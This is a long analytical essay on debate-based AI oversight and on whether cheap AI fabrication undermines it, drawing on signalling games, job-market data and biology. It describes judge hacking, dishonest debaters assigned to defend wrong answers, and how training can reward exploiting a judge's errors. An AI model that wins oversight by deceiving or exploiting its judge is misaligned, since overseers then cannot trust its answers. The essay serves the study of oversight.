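# Debate-based AI oversight when convincing evidence is cheap to fabricate

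## Debate, signalling games and the argument from cheap fabrication

Debate is a method for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides who wins. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that human raters approve of, but a rater may miss a subtle flaw. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate*, to address this problem. A second model of equal ability might find the flaw, and it would win the debate by pointing it out.

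When Irving and colleagues wrote their paper, dialogue models were far below human performance. Current models can write a persuasive false argument, with invented figures and sources, in seconds and at almost no cost. Economists and biologists have studied for decades when a listener can believe a speaker who would gain by lying, and their best-known answer is that lying has to take substantial effort or resources. If that is right, cheap fabrication threatens any method in which a judge learns the truth from AI systems with a stake in its decision.

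### One debate, and how its verdict becomes a reward

Irving and colleagues illustrate the rules with the question of where to go on vacation. Two debaters first state their answers, with Alice choosing Alaska and Bob choosing Bali. The human judge leans towards Bali because of the warm weather. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The judge, who had forgotten about the passport, switches to Alaska. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater can say nothing more to change the judge's mind, and resigns. If Alice has no reply about the passport, Bob wins with Bali.

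The debaters follow one line of objections and replies instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the time of year. A debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had answered Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska. Irving and colleagues argue that a single line is enough when both debaters are strong, and for an idealised judge they proved a theorem about how hard a question such a debate can settle.

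The verdict becomes a reward through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, receives a score for each and is adjusted to favour those that scored well. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model this way on mathematics problems, with Alice writing a solution and Bob attacking it. They took eight independent votes on each debate from a weaker judge model and used the average as the reward, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used the judge's confidence in a debater's position as the reward. In both cases, raising one debater's reward lowers the other's. After training, developers can ask the model for an answer without running a debate.

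This calculation does not use the true answer. Kenton and colleagues had reference answers to their problems but kept them out of debate training and used them only to measure accuracy, because debate is useful for questions where nobody has a reference answer. A debater therefore earns as much from a mistaken verdict as from a correct one. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors, instead of by being right, is called judge hacking, and training can reinforce it like any other way of winning.

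In the original design, both debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters often assign sides instead, so that one debater has to defend a wrong answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, instructs debaters to make winning their primary objective and forbids them to concede. The debater defending the correct answer is called the honest debater and its opponent the dishonest debater, regardless of their motives.

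Set-ups also differ in what a debater can offer as evidence. Bob's remark about two-week passports is a bare assertion. Arnesen and colleagues had their debaters argue about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Asked why a family in one story travels together, one debater answered that they were missionaries planning to colonise new planets, and quoted a character's plan to have many children. The other answered that they were after money, and quoted the grandfather on the hundred million dollars he had made. The researchers checked quotations against the text, so a debater could misrepresent a passage but could not pass off an invented one as genuine. Irving and colleagues consider some protection of this kind essential, because a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin is never shown.

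To measure what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer unopposed. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human approval, where the rater sees one polished answer and no objections. In the basic version that Arnesen and colleagues ran, the consultant defends an assigned answer that is correct half of the time, so a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%. Their judge model, before they retrained it, agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) instead let the consultant defend its own answer. They argued that forcing it to defend a wrong answer makes consultancy artificially weak, and so makes debate look better by comparison.

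In a prover-verifier game, provers write solutions to problems and a weaker verifier learns to accept only the correct ones. Elasky and colleagues describe the aim as producing reasoning that a small model can follow, which is different from reaching a true conclusion.

### Senders, receivers and three kinds of equilibrium

Economists model such situations as sender-receiver games, or signalling games. In the setup described in *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), the sender learns a fact that the receiver does not know and sends a message. The receiver sees the message and takes an action that affects them both. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) gave the classic analysis of a sender and receiver who want somewhat different actions, so that the sender can gain by distorting the truth. In a debate, the debaters are the senders, the judge is the receiver and the verdict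 is the action. The judge wants the correct answer to win and the dishonest debater wants it to lose, so their interests conflict about as sharply as the theory allows.

*Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994) describes a used-car sale in which the seller knows whether the car is good or bad, the buyer does not, and the seller may offer a warranty. Here, a service record replaces the warranty. The owner of a good car already has a genuine record, while the owner of a bad car can show one only by forging it, at a cost F, which the forger pays whether or not the car sells. In this example, half of all cars are good, the buyer gains $2,000 by buying a good car and loses $3,000 by buying a bad one, and any seller gains $4,000 from a sale. A buyer with no information would lose $500 on average by buying, and so declines. An equilibrium of this game is a pattern of behaviour in which neither side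 can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

If F is $5,000, forging costs more than the sale brings in, so only owners of good cars show records. The buyer buys whenever there is a record. This is a separating equilibrium, in which honest and dishonest senders behave differently and the buyer can therefore infer the truth from the message. The honest seller pays nothing to show a record, and the separation depends entirely on the cost of forging one.

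If F is $1,000, the arrangement fails, because an owner of a bad car would pay $1,000 to gain $4,000. But if all of them forged, the buyer would stop buying, and forging would no longer pay. In the stable outcome, two-thirds of the owners of bad cars forge a record, so three in five cars with a record are good. The buyer's expected gain (0.6 × $2,000) then equals the expected loss (0.4 × $3,000), so the buyer does equally well by buying or declining. The buyer buys a car with a record one time in four, which gives a forger $1,000 on average, the same as the cost of forging. In a partly honest equilibrium like this one, some liars imitate honest senders, and the receiver believes the message only some of the time.

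As F falls from $4,000 toward zero, the share of bad-car owners who forge stays at two-thirds, but the buyer buys less often, so honest sellers lose sales. The buyer's rate of buying is F divided by $4,000, so it reaches zero at F = 0. Every seller then shows a record, the buyer ignores it, and no cars are sold. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which all senders behave alike and the buyer learns nothing from the message.

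The middle case also appears in biological models. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, analyse a game in which a child begs a parent for food. When begging is cheap, but not free, there is a stable mixture, which they call a hybrid equilibrium, in which some healthy children beg and some parents refuse.

A game can have several equilibria. Even with F at $5,000, there is an equilibrium in which buyers assume every record is forged and buy nothing, so sellers don't show records. Game theorists usually discard this equilibrium as unreasonable, because no owner of a bad car could profit from forging at that price, but a designer of oversight methods would want a guarantee that it can't occur. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) therefore defines a debate protocol as successful if, in every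 equilibrium, the answering AI answers almost all questions correctly.

### Fabrication, refutation and checking

The car sale has one sender and one cost, F. A debate adds a second sender who wants the first to lose, and this introduces two more costs, which people often include in "the cost of lying". Suppose a rival dealer inspects the forged record. The fabrication cost is what the forger spent to make the record convincing. The refutation cost is what the rival spends to find a flaw, for example that the garage whose stamp appears on the last page had closed the year before. The checking cost is what the buyer then spends to confirm that the garage had closed, which might take a single phone call.

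Each of the three can change without the others. A language model may make fabrication almost effortless without making the phone call any easier. The same model may also make refutation easier, because the rival can use it to search the record for inconsistencies. Irving and colleagues give a case in which refuting and checking are both hard. One debater claims that the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long is in Lemma 23.8. Finding that mistake took great skill, but the judge does not know what most of the words in the lemma mean and cannot tell whether it is a mistake. The debate has to continue until the dispute comes down to an inference simple enough for the judge to check.

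Experiments suggest that checking deserves separate attention. Elasky and colleagues paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. A critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings and had no effect in the other two. In those two, the critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges verified far less once a critic had spoken, treating the objection as testimony to summarise. Five pairings are too few to show which of these problems mattered more. *Verification Required* (2026) provides similar evidence from a game in which language models play both sender and receiver. In reruns with one pair of models, weaker verifiability shifted the advantage to the sender, and the receiver did worse.

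### The argument from cheap fabrication

With these terms in place, the case against debate has four steps.

1. When interests conflict, communication stays honest only if lying is costly.
2. AI removes the cost of lying.
3. Debate and similar protocols depend on that cost.
4. So debate and similar protocols fail once AI can fabricate cheaply.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, so a defender of debate has to reject or narrow at least one of them.

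The best-known account linking honesty to costly lying is Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle in biology, which holds that signals are reliable because they are costly to send. Taken literally, the principle is too strong, because *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) derives equilibria in which honest signals cost the sender nothing or even benefit it, much as the genuine service record costs its owner nothing. Senders in these models stay honest because they would do worse by departing from the honest signal, so the result is compatible with the narrower claim that honesty depends on lying being costly. That claim could still be wrong as a general rule, because Sobel describes conditions under which messages that cost nothing and that nobody can check still carry information, for instance when interests partly agree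 or when the receiver can compare two senders.

The best measurements supporting the claim that AI removes the effort behind a signal come from job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation more closely tailored to the job raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring took effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52% after an AI writing tool was introduced, and that employers turned to work histories instead.

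A false argument has to convince someone of a falsehood, however, whereas a tailored letter only has to look as if it took effort. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives mixed evidence on whether that is harder. In first trials, language models persuaded people 82% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 60% when arguing for a false one. In final trials the figures were 81% and 78%, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The premise could be wrong if true arguments remain more persuasive than false ones when text takes no effort to produce, or if some evidence stays hard to fake. One example of such evidence is the supervised work trial, which Vaccari (2026) contrasts with the written application in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*.

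Debate may not depend on lies being hard to make. Irving and colleagues rest the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they call the truth of this an empirical matter for any particular setting. The claim compares lying with refuting and sets no minimum difficulty for lying. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) gives the everyday version, in which the party on the right side will generally have more and better arguments available. If a model can invent arguments and examples without limit, the wrong side need never run short. But a lie that takes no effort to make still loses the debate if the honest debater has the resources to find the flaw and the judge has the resources to confirm it. When an audience member asked whether training debaters to win would teach them to lie and manipulate, the speaker in the talk *Empirical Progress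 on Debate* answered that the safeguard has to be the other debater, who can point the lies out.

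## Costly signals and what happens when imitation gets cheap

The link between honesty and costly lying originated separately in Michael Spence's 1973 model of job applicants and Amotz Zahavi's 1975 hypothesis about the displays of male birds.

### Diplomas, plumage and begging

In the simplest version of Spence's model, some workers produce 1 unit for their employer and others produce 2, but employers cannot tell them apart. Education makes nobody more productive, but an amount y of it costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers only y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a required amount, y*, and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement raises a worker's wage by 1. Less productive workers skip the education if y* is above 1, and more productive workers get it if y*/2 is below 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly, and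 employers who use it find that the workers who meet it do produce more. A requirement of 1.9 sorts them no better than one of 1.1, but it costs the more productive workers 0.95 instead of 0.55.

Zahavi proposed that ornaments such as the peacock's tail, which seem to reduce a male's chances of survival, are useful because of that burden, since surviving with it demonstrates quality. Without the burden, he argued, cheats would copy the display until females ignored it. He later extended the idea to all biological signals, writing that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) traces how this controversial proposal won wide acceptance after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990. In Grafen's model, males choose how large a display to produce, and each increase harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. Better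 males therefore choose larger displays, and females can infer quality from what they see. Grafen concluded that his model vindicated Zahavi.

John Maynard Smith simplified Grafen's model into the Sir Philip Sidney game, named after an Elizabethan soldier who, according to legend, gave his water to another wounded man. A child knows whether it is needy or healthy and may beg at a cost *c*. The parent sees only whether the child begs, then decides whether to feed it. In the version that Kane and Zollman use, an unfed child loses *a* if it is needy and *b* if it is healthy, and a parent who feeds the child loses *d*. Because they are related, each also counts the other's gains and losses, weighted by *k*.

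Let a = 0.8, b = 0.3, d = 0.2 and k = 0.5. Feeding a needy child is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the parent, more than the 0.2 the parent loses, but feeding a healthy child is worth only 0.15. The healthy child still wants the food, because it gains 0.3 and counts only half of the parent's 0.2 loss, for a net gain of 0.2. Begging is honest if a child loses more by begging than the healthy child's net gain of 0.2 but less than the needy child's net gain of 0.7.

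### The two-type condition

The worker and the child obey the same pair of inequalities. Let W be what a sender gains by being believed, c_T what the signal costs a truthful sender, and c_F what it costs a liar, which is the fabrication cost. If the receiver believes the signal, a truthful sender gains W − c_T by sending it and a liar gains W − c_F. Truthful senders send it and liars do not when

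c_T ≤ W ≤ c_F.

All signals are then true, so the receiver has no reason to stop believing them. In Spence's model, W is 1, c_T is y*/2 and c_F is y*. In the begging game, the signal has the same cost for both kinds of children, but they gain different amounts from food, so W needs two values, W_T for truthful senders and W_F for liars. The condition becomes c_T ≤ W_T and W_F ≤ c_F.

Suppose a funder offers a $12,000 grant to researchers who report that a treatment works. Of every 100 researchers, 40 have a treatment that works and 60 have a useless one, and each knows which. The funder wants to pay only when it is at least two-thirds sure that the treatment works. A researcher with a working treatment can run a real trial to document it for $3,000, while one with a useless treatment has to fabricate the trial.

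| Cost of fabricating a trial | Researchers who fabricate, out of 60 | Chance that the funder pays for a report | Average gain of an honest researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 0 | 100% | $9,000 |
| $9,000 | 20 | 75% | $6,000 |
| $6,000 | 20 | 50% | $3,000 |
| $3,000 | 20 | 25% | $0 |
| $1,000 | 0 (nobody reports) | 0% | $0 |

If fabrication costs $15,000, it costs more than the grant, so every report is true. Between $3,000 and $12,000, there is a partly honest equilibrium, as in the car sale. 20 of the 60 fabricate, so 40 of the 60 reports are true, exactly the two-thirds that the funder needs. If fewer researchers fabricated, the funder would pay for every report, which would lead more of them to fabricate. The funder would stop paying if more than 20 did.

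A liar who spends c_F for a chance at W breaks even when the probability of receiving W is c_F/W, so the funder pays with that probability.

All this assumes that the funder would refuse to pay without evidence. If 70 treatments in 100 worked, the funder would be more than two-thirds sure that a treatment worked before reading its report. Once fabrication cost less than $12,000, everyone with a useless treatment could fabricate evidence and the funder would still pay for every report, so 30% of the grants would go to useless treatments. Lowering the cost from $11,000 to nothing would not change this.

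### When faking costs less than honest inquiry

An honest researcher's average gain in the partly honest equilibrium is (c_F/W) × W − c_T = c_F − c_T. It reaches zero when fabrication becomes as cheap as a real trial, and below that point the equilibrium disappears. Suppose fabrication costs $1,000. Honest researchers will run a $3,000 trial only if the funder pays for at least one report in four. At that rate, a fabricated report costs $1,000 and brings in $3,000 on average, so all 60 researchers with useless treatments send one. Only 40% of reports are then true, so the funder stops paying. No report can persuade the funder, even though fabrication still costs $1,000. In the car sale, some trust survived until forging a service record was free, because a genuine record cost its owner nothing.

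Language models make this case more likely wherever evidence has to come from outside the text. A model can take just seconds to write up a trial that never took place, but it cannot recruit patients for a real one. In mathematics and programming, models have also made honest work much easier, so c_T has fallen along with c_F, and which is lower may vary by task.

Honest senders can keep sending reports even when their costs are higher than a fabricator's, if they gain more from being believed. The receiver believes reports at a rate of c_F/W_F, the fabricator's cost divided by its gain from being believed. An honest sender at least breaks even when that rate is no lower than c_T/W_T, the same ratio for honest senders. Suppose a trial costs $3,000, fabricating one costs $1,000, and the funder pays for one report in twelve. The owner of a working treatment would still run the trial if the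 treatment would bring in $48,000 through later sales.

Vaccari analyses a market in which AI use causes a similar reversal. Weaker applicants save more effort per unit of assistance, so they start buying it for less demanding work than stronger applicants do. Over a range of quality, a weak applicant with assistance can produce a better application at lower cost than a strong applicant working by hand. Strong applicants may still distinguish themselves by submitting something much better, but if that costs more than recognition is worth, everyone submits the same thing and gets the same assessment. Even when strong applicants do distinguish themselves, they may have to produce so much more than before that the extra effort outweighs what AI saved them. An employer who saw only that applications were still informative would not notice that strong applicants were worse off.

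Consultancy, where a single AI argues unopposed, fits the one-sender model more closely than debate does. Training that rewards only the judge's approval does not penalize the consultant for effort, so c_T and c_F are both close to zero in terms of reward. Honesty would then have to depend on true arguments being easier to find or more convincing than false ones, or on the other conditions under which costless messages can be informative.

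### What honest senders pay and what liars would pay

The two-type condition sets an upper limit on c_T but no lower limit, so an honest signal can cost nothing, like the genuine service record, or even benefit its sender. Penn and Számadó base their critique of Zahavi on this point. They argue that the costs honest senders bear at equilibrium are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty, and that Grafen's model never supported the handicap principle. Zahavi held that signals must be wasteful to be reliable. But in Grafen's model, males signal efficiently, each balancing the gain in matings against the loss in survival, and the signal stays honest because that balance differs between high-quality and low-quality males.

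Számadó and colleagues proved a general version for signals of continuously varying strength. A signaller asks for some amount z of a resource and receives a benefit B(z), to which the model adds a trade-off function T, covering whatever else the signal costs or brings. At an honest equilibrium the signaller asks for exactly the amount ẑ that the receiver wants to give. Near that point,

T = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

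D is an honest signaller's net cost or reward at equilibrium. The second term cancels the benefit of asking for slightly more, and the third, with ε positive, makes any departure from ẑ a loss. Honesty constrains those two terms but not D, which can be positive, zero or negative (a net reward). The result applies to signallers who are already taking part. The cost of honest signalling still matters when it grows large enough to drive honest signallers out, as the funder example shows.

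*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) tested the distinction on 196 students in Budapest. In each round, senders learned whether they were of high or low quality and chose one of two meaningless symbols. Receivers saw the symbol and decided whether to give the sender a resource, which was worth 1,200 forints to either type of sender. Receivers earned 1,200 forints themselves if they gave to a high-quality sender or refused a low-quality one, and nothing otherwise. In the treatments designed to support honesty, switching to the more expensive symbol cost low-quality senders an extra 1,500 forints and high-quality senders an extra 200. The 1,200 at stake lay between the two, as the condition requires. In other treatments, the extra cost was either 1,500 or zero for all senders. Separately, the researchers varied whether high-quality senders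 paid 100 forints for the more expensive symbol, got it free or received 100 for using it.

Symbols matched the sender's quality 71% of the time when the extra cost depended on quality, compared with 56% when it was equally high for everyone and 49% when there was none. The rate did not differ significantly whether honest senders paid for their symbol (60%), got it free (57%) or were rewarded for using it (59%). This supports the critics, although 100 forints is small compared with a prize of 1,200, so the experiment provides little evidence about large honest costs. Behaviour also fell well short of what the theory predicts. In the last rounds, more than 90% of low-quality senders avoided the expensive symbol, but only about 65% of high-quality senders used it, and receivers made the right decision just 58% of the time.

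The critique is useful for debate because it implies that anything a liar stands to lose can deter lying, just as a fabrication cost does. An opponent who gets a lie rejected with probability r cuts the expected gain from lying to (1 − r)W, so a fabrication cost of c_F ≥ (1 − r)W is enough to keep the sender honest. With $12,000 at stake and nine lies in ten refuted, fabrication has to cost $1,200 instead of $12,000. This assumes the opponent can't talk the judge out of true claims, which would reduce the honest sender's gain as well. If fabrication is free, lying is still profitable for any r below 1, unless a refuted liar also loses something else, such as a fine.

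Kane and Zollman had already answered the handicap principle differently, suggesting that full honesty may be the wrong thing to explain. In the begging example, a cost of 0.1 is too low to deter healthy children. If only needy children beg, parents feed every child that begs, so healthy children gain by begging too. Parents then do better to refuse, and begging is no longer worth its cost. As long as fewer than one child in five is needy, this cycle has a balance point where some healthy children beg and parents feed half of the children that beg. As before, that fraction is the cost, 0.1, divided by the healthy child's net gain, 0.2.

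They simulated populations in which successful strategies become more common, to see which outcome evolution would reach. They drew 1,000 random versions of the game that had a fully honest equilibrium and started each from 1,000 random populations. In almost half of these games, hardly any starting population ended up honest. Partly honest equilibria evolved much more often in the games where the cost of begging was too low for full honesty. They were also the more likely result when children could choose between a low-cost and a high-cost signal. They evolved most readily when the cost was low but not close to zero, because near zero the equilibrium is so close to complete refusal that populations rarely reached it.

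The simulations support the view that a signal that is easy to produce can remain partly informative. They also show that a population may never reach an honest equilibrium even when one exists. This is also a concern for reinforcement learning, because it too makes successful behaviour more frequent.

### A cheaper letter of recommendation

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) applies this reasoning to a professor who writes a letter for a student. The student is equally likely to be strong or typical, and only the professor knows which. The professor loses 4 by writing a strong letter and nothing by writing a weak one. The professor gains 10 if an employer hires a strong student and 6 if it hires a typical one. The employer gains 1 from a strong student, loses 2 from a typical one and gets nothing by not hiring.

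A cost of 4 is too low to keep the letters fully honest, which would require a cost between 6 and 10. In the informative equilibrium, the professor writes strong letters for all strong students and half of the typical ones. Two-thirds of strong letters then describe strong students, so the employer's expected gain from acting on one (2/3 × 1) equals the expected loss (1/3 × 2), and the employer is indifferent. The employer acts on a strong letter two times in three, which gives the professor an expected benefit of 6 × 2/3 = 4 for a typical student, equal to the cost of the letter.

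Now an AI assistant reduces the cost of a strong letter from 4 to 1. The professor still exaggerates for half of the typical students, because that share depends only on the employer's gains and losses. But the employer now acts on only one strong letter in six, which makes the professor's expected gain from exaggerating (6 × 1/6) equal to the new cost of 1. A strong student's chance of being hired falls from 2/3 to 1/6, and a typical student's from 1/3 to 1/12. Although the professor saves 3 on every strong letter, the professor's average payoff falls from 4/3 to 1/3. Professors would do better if they could promise not to use the assistant, but the employer could not check whether they kept the promise.

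The employer's average payoff is zero at both costs, the same as from ignoring letters. It would be 1/2 if letters cost 6 or more. A partly honest letter raises the probability that a student is strong from one in two to two in three, but a receiver who can only accept or reject gains nothing from that information. An overseer who wants the right answer, not just a partly true message, would get little from such an equilibrium.

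In this model a strong letter costs the professor the same for either kind of student, so c_F never drops below c_T. The honest professor still writes strong letters because a strong student's success is worth 10 to the professor and a weak student's is worth only 6. If the professor valued both students' success equally, strong and weak letters would carry no information at any cost that was the same for both students.

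### Job applications and scientific papers

In *Undermining Mental Proof*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) call an observable action a "mental proof" if it certifies something hidden in a person's mind, such as an intention or knowledge. They argue that AI can undermine these proofs by making the actions easy. Written job applications provide the most detailed test of this argument so far.

Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com from 2021 to 2024, and found that tailored proposals lost their value to employers. They used a language model to score each proposal on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had read the job post and understood how complex the task was. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the post and the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT. Among proposals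 from the platform's own AI tool, higher scores went with less effort, the reverse of the earlier pattern.

AI may also change how productive workers are and which jobs employers post, so a simple comparison of hiring before and after ChatGPT would mix several effects. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert fitted a Spence-style model to pre-ChatGPT data. In the model, workers choose a price and an amount of effort, more able workers find effort easier, and employers estimate ability from the proposal, the price and the worker's record. The estimated correlation between the proposal's score and ability was 0.55. When they simulated the same market without proposals, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

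Part of the change comes from competition on price. Abler workers tend to have higher costs, so they are hired less often when employers can compare little besides price. In the simulation, average wages fell by 5% and workers' total gains by 4%, while employers gained slightly because lower wages made up for weaker hires. These figures are simulated, not observed, and assume that the signal disappears completely while everything else stays the same. They also depend on ability estimates inferred from workers' prices and effort.

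Cui and colleagues studied the actual market over eight months in 2023 and found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages after the AI writing tool arrived. That is compatible with the simulation, because workers used the tool for only 17% of letters. But the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened in the first month, for letters written with and without the tool, and it weakened more among experienced employers. The correlation between callbacks and the platform's score for past work rose by 22%. Employers moved to a signal that is harder to fake, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Employers may also learn little about ability from it, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and workers' other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in ability.

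AI can make experts either harder or easier to tell from imitators. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models a pitch as reflecting the sender's effort and expertise, plus a boost from AI that varies from person to person. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, it only adds noise. If it goes mainly to people with little expertise, it usually brings their pitches closer to those of experts. If it goes mainly to experts, and strongly enough, it makes them easier to recognise. In the two-type condition, AI lowers both c_T and c_F, and the effect on honesty depends on which falls more.

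Cowgill and colleagues tested this with job candidates and entrepreneurs who wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and with employers and investors who tried to judge the writers' expertise. On average, access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4–9% and their demand for costlier evidence, such as background investigations, by about 6–9%. When the writers came from countries where English is not the main language, experts gained more from the tool than non-experts did, and evaluators became more accurate. The average loss of accuracy was modest, and the tools were weaker than current ones, but the improvement in this group counts against any general rule that making writing easier destroys information.

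In science, the old link between complex writing and quality has reversed for AI-assisted papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024, using word patterns in the abstracts to identify which were written with AI. More complex writing went with a lower chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue for AI-assisted papers, but a higher chance for the rest. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

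The study cannot show that AI caused the reversal, because authors chose whether to use it and the detector misses those who heavily edit its output. It is plausible that authors with weaker results used AI more. A reader who knew which papers were AI-assisted could still learn something from how complex the prose was, but journals and reviewers usually do not know.

### Readers who do not become sceptical

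In a partly honest equilibrium, the receiver believes messages less as fabrication gets easier. The employers on Freelancer.com did something like this, but Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, found that ordinary readers did not. In November 2024 they showed 647 Americans an email in which someone called Alex thanked a friend, applied for a job as a nanny or a data analyst, or gave feedback on a colleague's project. ChatGPT had written all the emails. Some participants were told that Alex had used AI, some that Alex had written every word, some that it could be either, and some were told nothing.

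Participants who knew that AI had written the email thought much less of Alex. Those who were told nothing rated Alex as highly as those who believed Alex had written it alone, even though 46% of the sample had used AI for their own messages in the previous two weeks. Those told that it was uncertain who had written the email rated Alex only slightly lower. If their ratings were a weighted average of the ratings for human and AI authorship, they put the chance that AI had written it at 19%.

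Misplaced trust of this kind leads to a different type of error. In the letter model, an employer who kept acting on two strong letters in three after the cost fell to 1 would soon receive strong letters for every student. This employer would hire typical students and lose 0.5 on average with each hire, whereas the sceptical employer turns away most strong students. A judge in a debate can make either error, by discounting true arguments because false ones are just as polished, or by believing the polished false ones.

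Zhu and Molnar's participants read one imaginary email with nothing at stake, so professional evaluators may do better. Cui and colleagues suggest that experienced employers reacted more strongly because they knew the pool of applicants. Another possible reason is that employers find out whether the people they hired could do the work. Judges in debate-based oversight are often closer to the reader of a thank-you note, who never learns who wrote it, because they may never learn the right answer.

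## Cheap talk between an overseer and opposed debaters

Economists call messages cheap talk when they cost nothing, anyone can send them and nobody can check them. Cheap talk can still be informative when interests partly agree, and Crawford and Sobel showed that the receiver can learn more from it when the two sides' preferences are closer.

### One adviser with a known bias

Suppose an engineer knows the share θ of a city's repair budget that a bridge needs. The mayor knows only that θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The mayor wants to spend θ, the engineer wants to spend θ + b, and both know the bias b. Each loses the square of the distance between actual spending and their own ideal.

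If the mayor took exact figures at face value, the engineer would add b to all of them. Rough figures work better. With b = 1/40, the engineer can report which of four ranges contains θ: 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.6, or 0.6 to 1. The mayor then spends the midpoint of that range, which is 0.05, 0.2, 0.45 or 0.8. If θ is 0.3, the engineer would like to spend 0.325, which is halfway between 0.2 and 0.45. If θ is slightly lower, the engineer prefers 0.2, and if it is slightly higher, 0.45. The same is true at the other boundaries. The engineer therefore always reports the correct range, since exaggerating would raise spending by more than the engineer wants.

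Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, restate the general formula. With N ranges, the boundaries are

a_n = n/N − 2n(N − n)b,

so each range is 4b wider than the one below it. The lowest range must have a positive width, which requires 2N(N − 1)b < 1. The largest N that satisfies this gives the mayor the most information.

| Bias b | Largest N | Boundaries | Mayor's average loss |
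|---|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | 4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.008 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

The mayor would suffer a loss of 0.083 with no advice. In every row, the engineer faces no direct penalty for lying. The first premise of the argument from cheap fabrication, that communication stays honest only if lying is penalized, is therefore false when interests conflict only mildly. However small the bias, there is always an equilibrium in which the mayor ignores the engineer.

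Communication is harder when the sender wants the same outcome regardless of the truth. If the engineer wanted as much spending as possible, the engineer would always send whichever message led to the most spending. Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, notes that such a sender can communicate nothing in Sobel and Crawford's setting. A consultant whose only reward is the judge's agreement is in the same position.

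There are exceptions when the receiver has several things to decide. A salesperson who earns the same commission on two cars has no reason to lie about which is better. But Barton shows that this kind of communication generally disappears once the sender's preferences vary slightly in ways the receiver can't observe, for instance if one car secretly earns the salesperson a slightly higher commission.

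### A second adviser

Krishna and Morgan added a second adviser who also knows θ. If both advisers want to spend too much, the mayor does best to consult only the less biased one. If one wants to spend too much and the other too little, consulting both can be much better than consulting either alone.

Suppose an accountant who wants to spend less than θ speaks first. The engineer, with b = 0.1, can then agree or object, but an objection has to name a figure at least 0.2 higher than the accountant's. The mayor follows the engineer if there is an objection and the accountant if there is none.

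Let θ be 0.5. If the accountant says 0.5, the engineer, whose ideal is 0.6, gains nothing by objecting, because the lowest figure the engineer can object with is 0.7, which is as far from 0.6 as 0.5 is. If the accountant says 0.45, the engineer will object with 0.65. Lying would raise spending above 0.5, so the accountant tells the truth.

This works whenever θ is below 0.8. Above that, an adviser who objected would have to name more than the whole budget, so the threat to object is no longer credible. The engineer alone could tell the mayor only whether θ was above or below 0.3. With both advisers, the mayor learns the exact value of θ four times out of five, even though talking is still free. According to the published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adding a chance for rebuttal can make the advisers reveal θ every time.

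These results, which look encouraging for debate, depend on the engineer being moderate. The accountant's truthful figure stands because the engineer would dislike overspending by too much. Krishna and Morgan call an adviser an extremist if, whatever the truth, the adviser prefers the most extreme decision on their own side to the correct one. In this example, that means a bias of at least 1/2. Two opposed extremists reveal nothing, which Krishna and Morgan call the crossfire effect. Even when one adviser is moderate, the speaking order can matter. In one of their examples, the advisers reveal some information only if the extremist speaks first.

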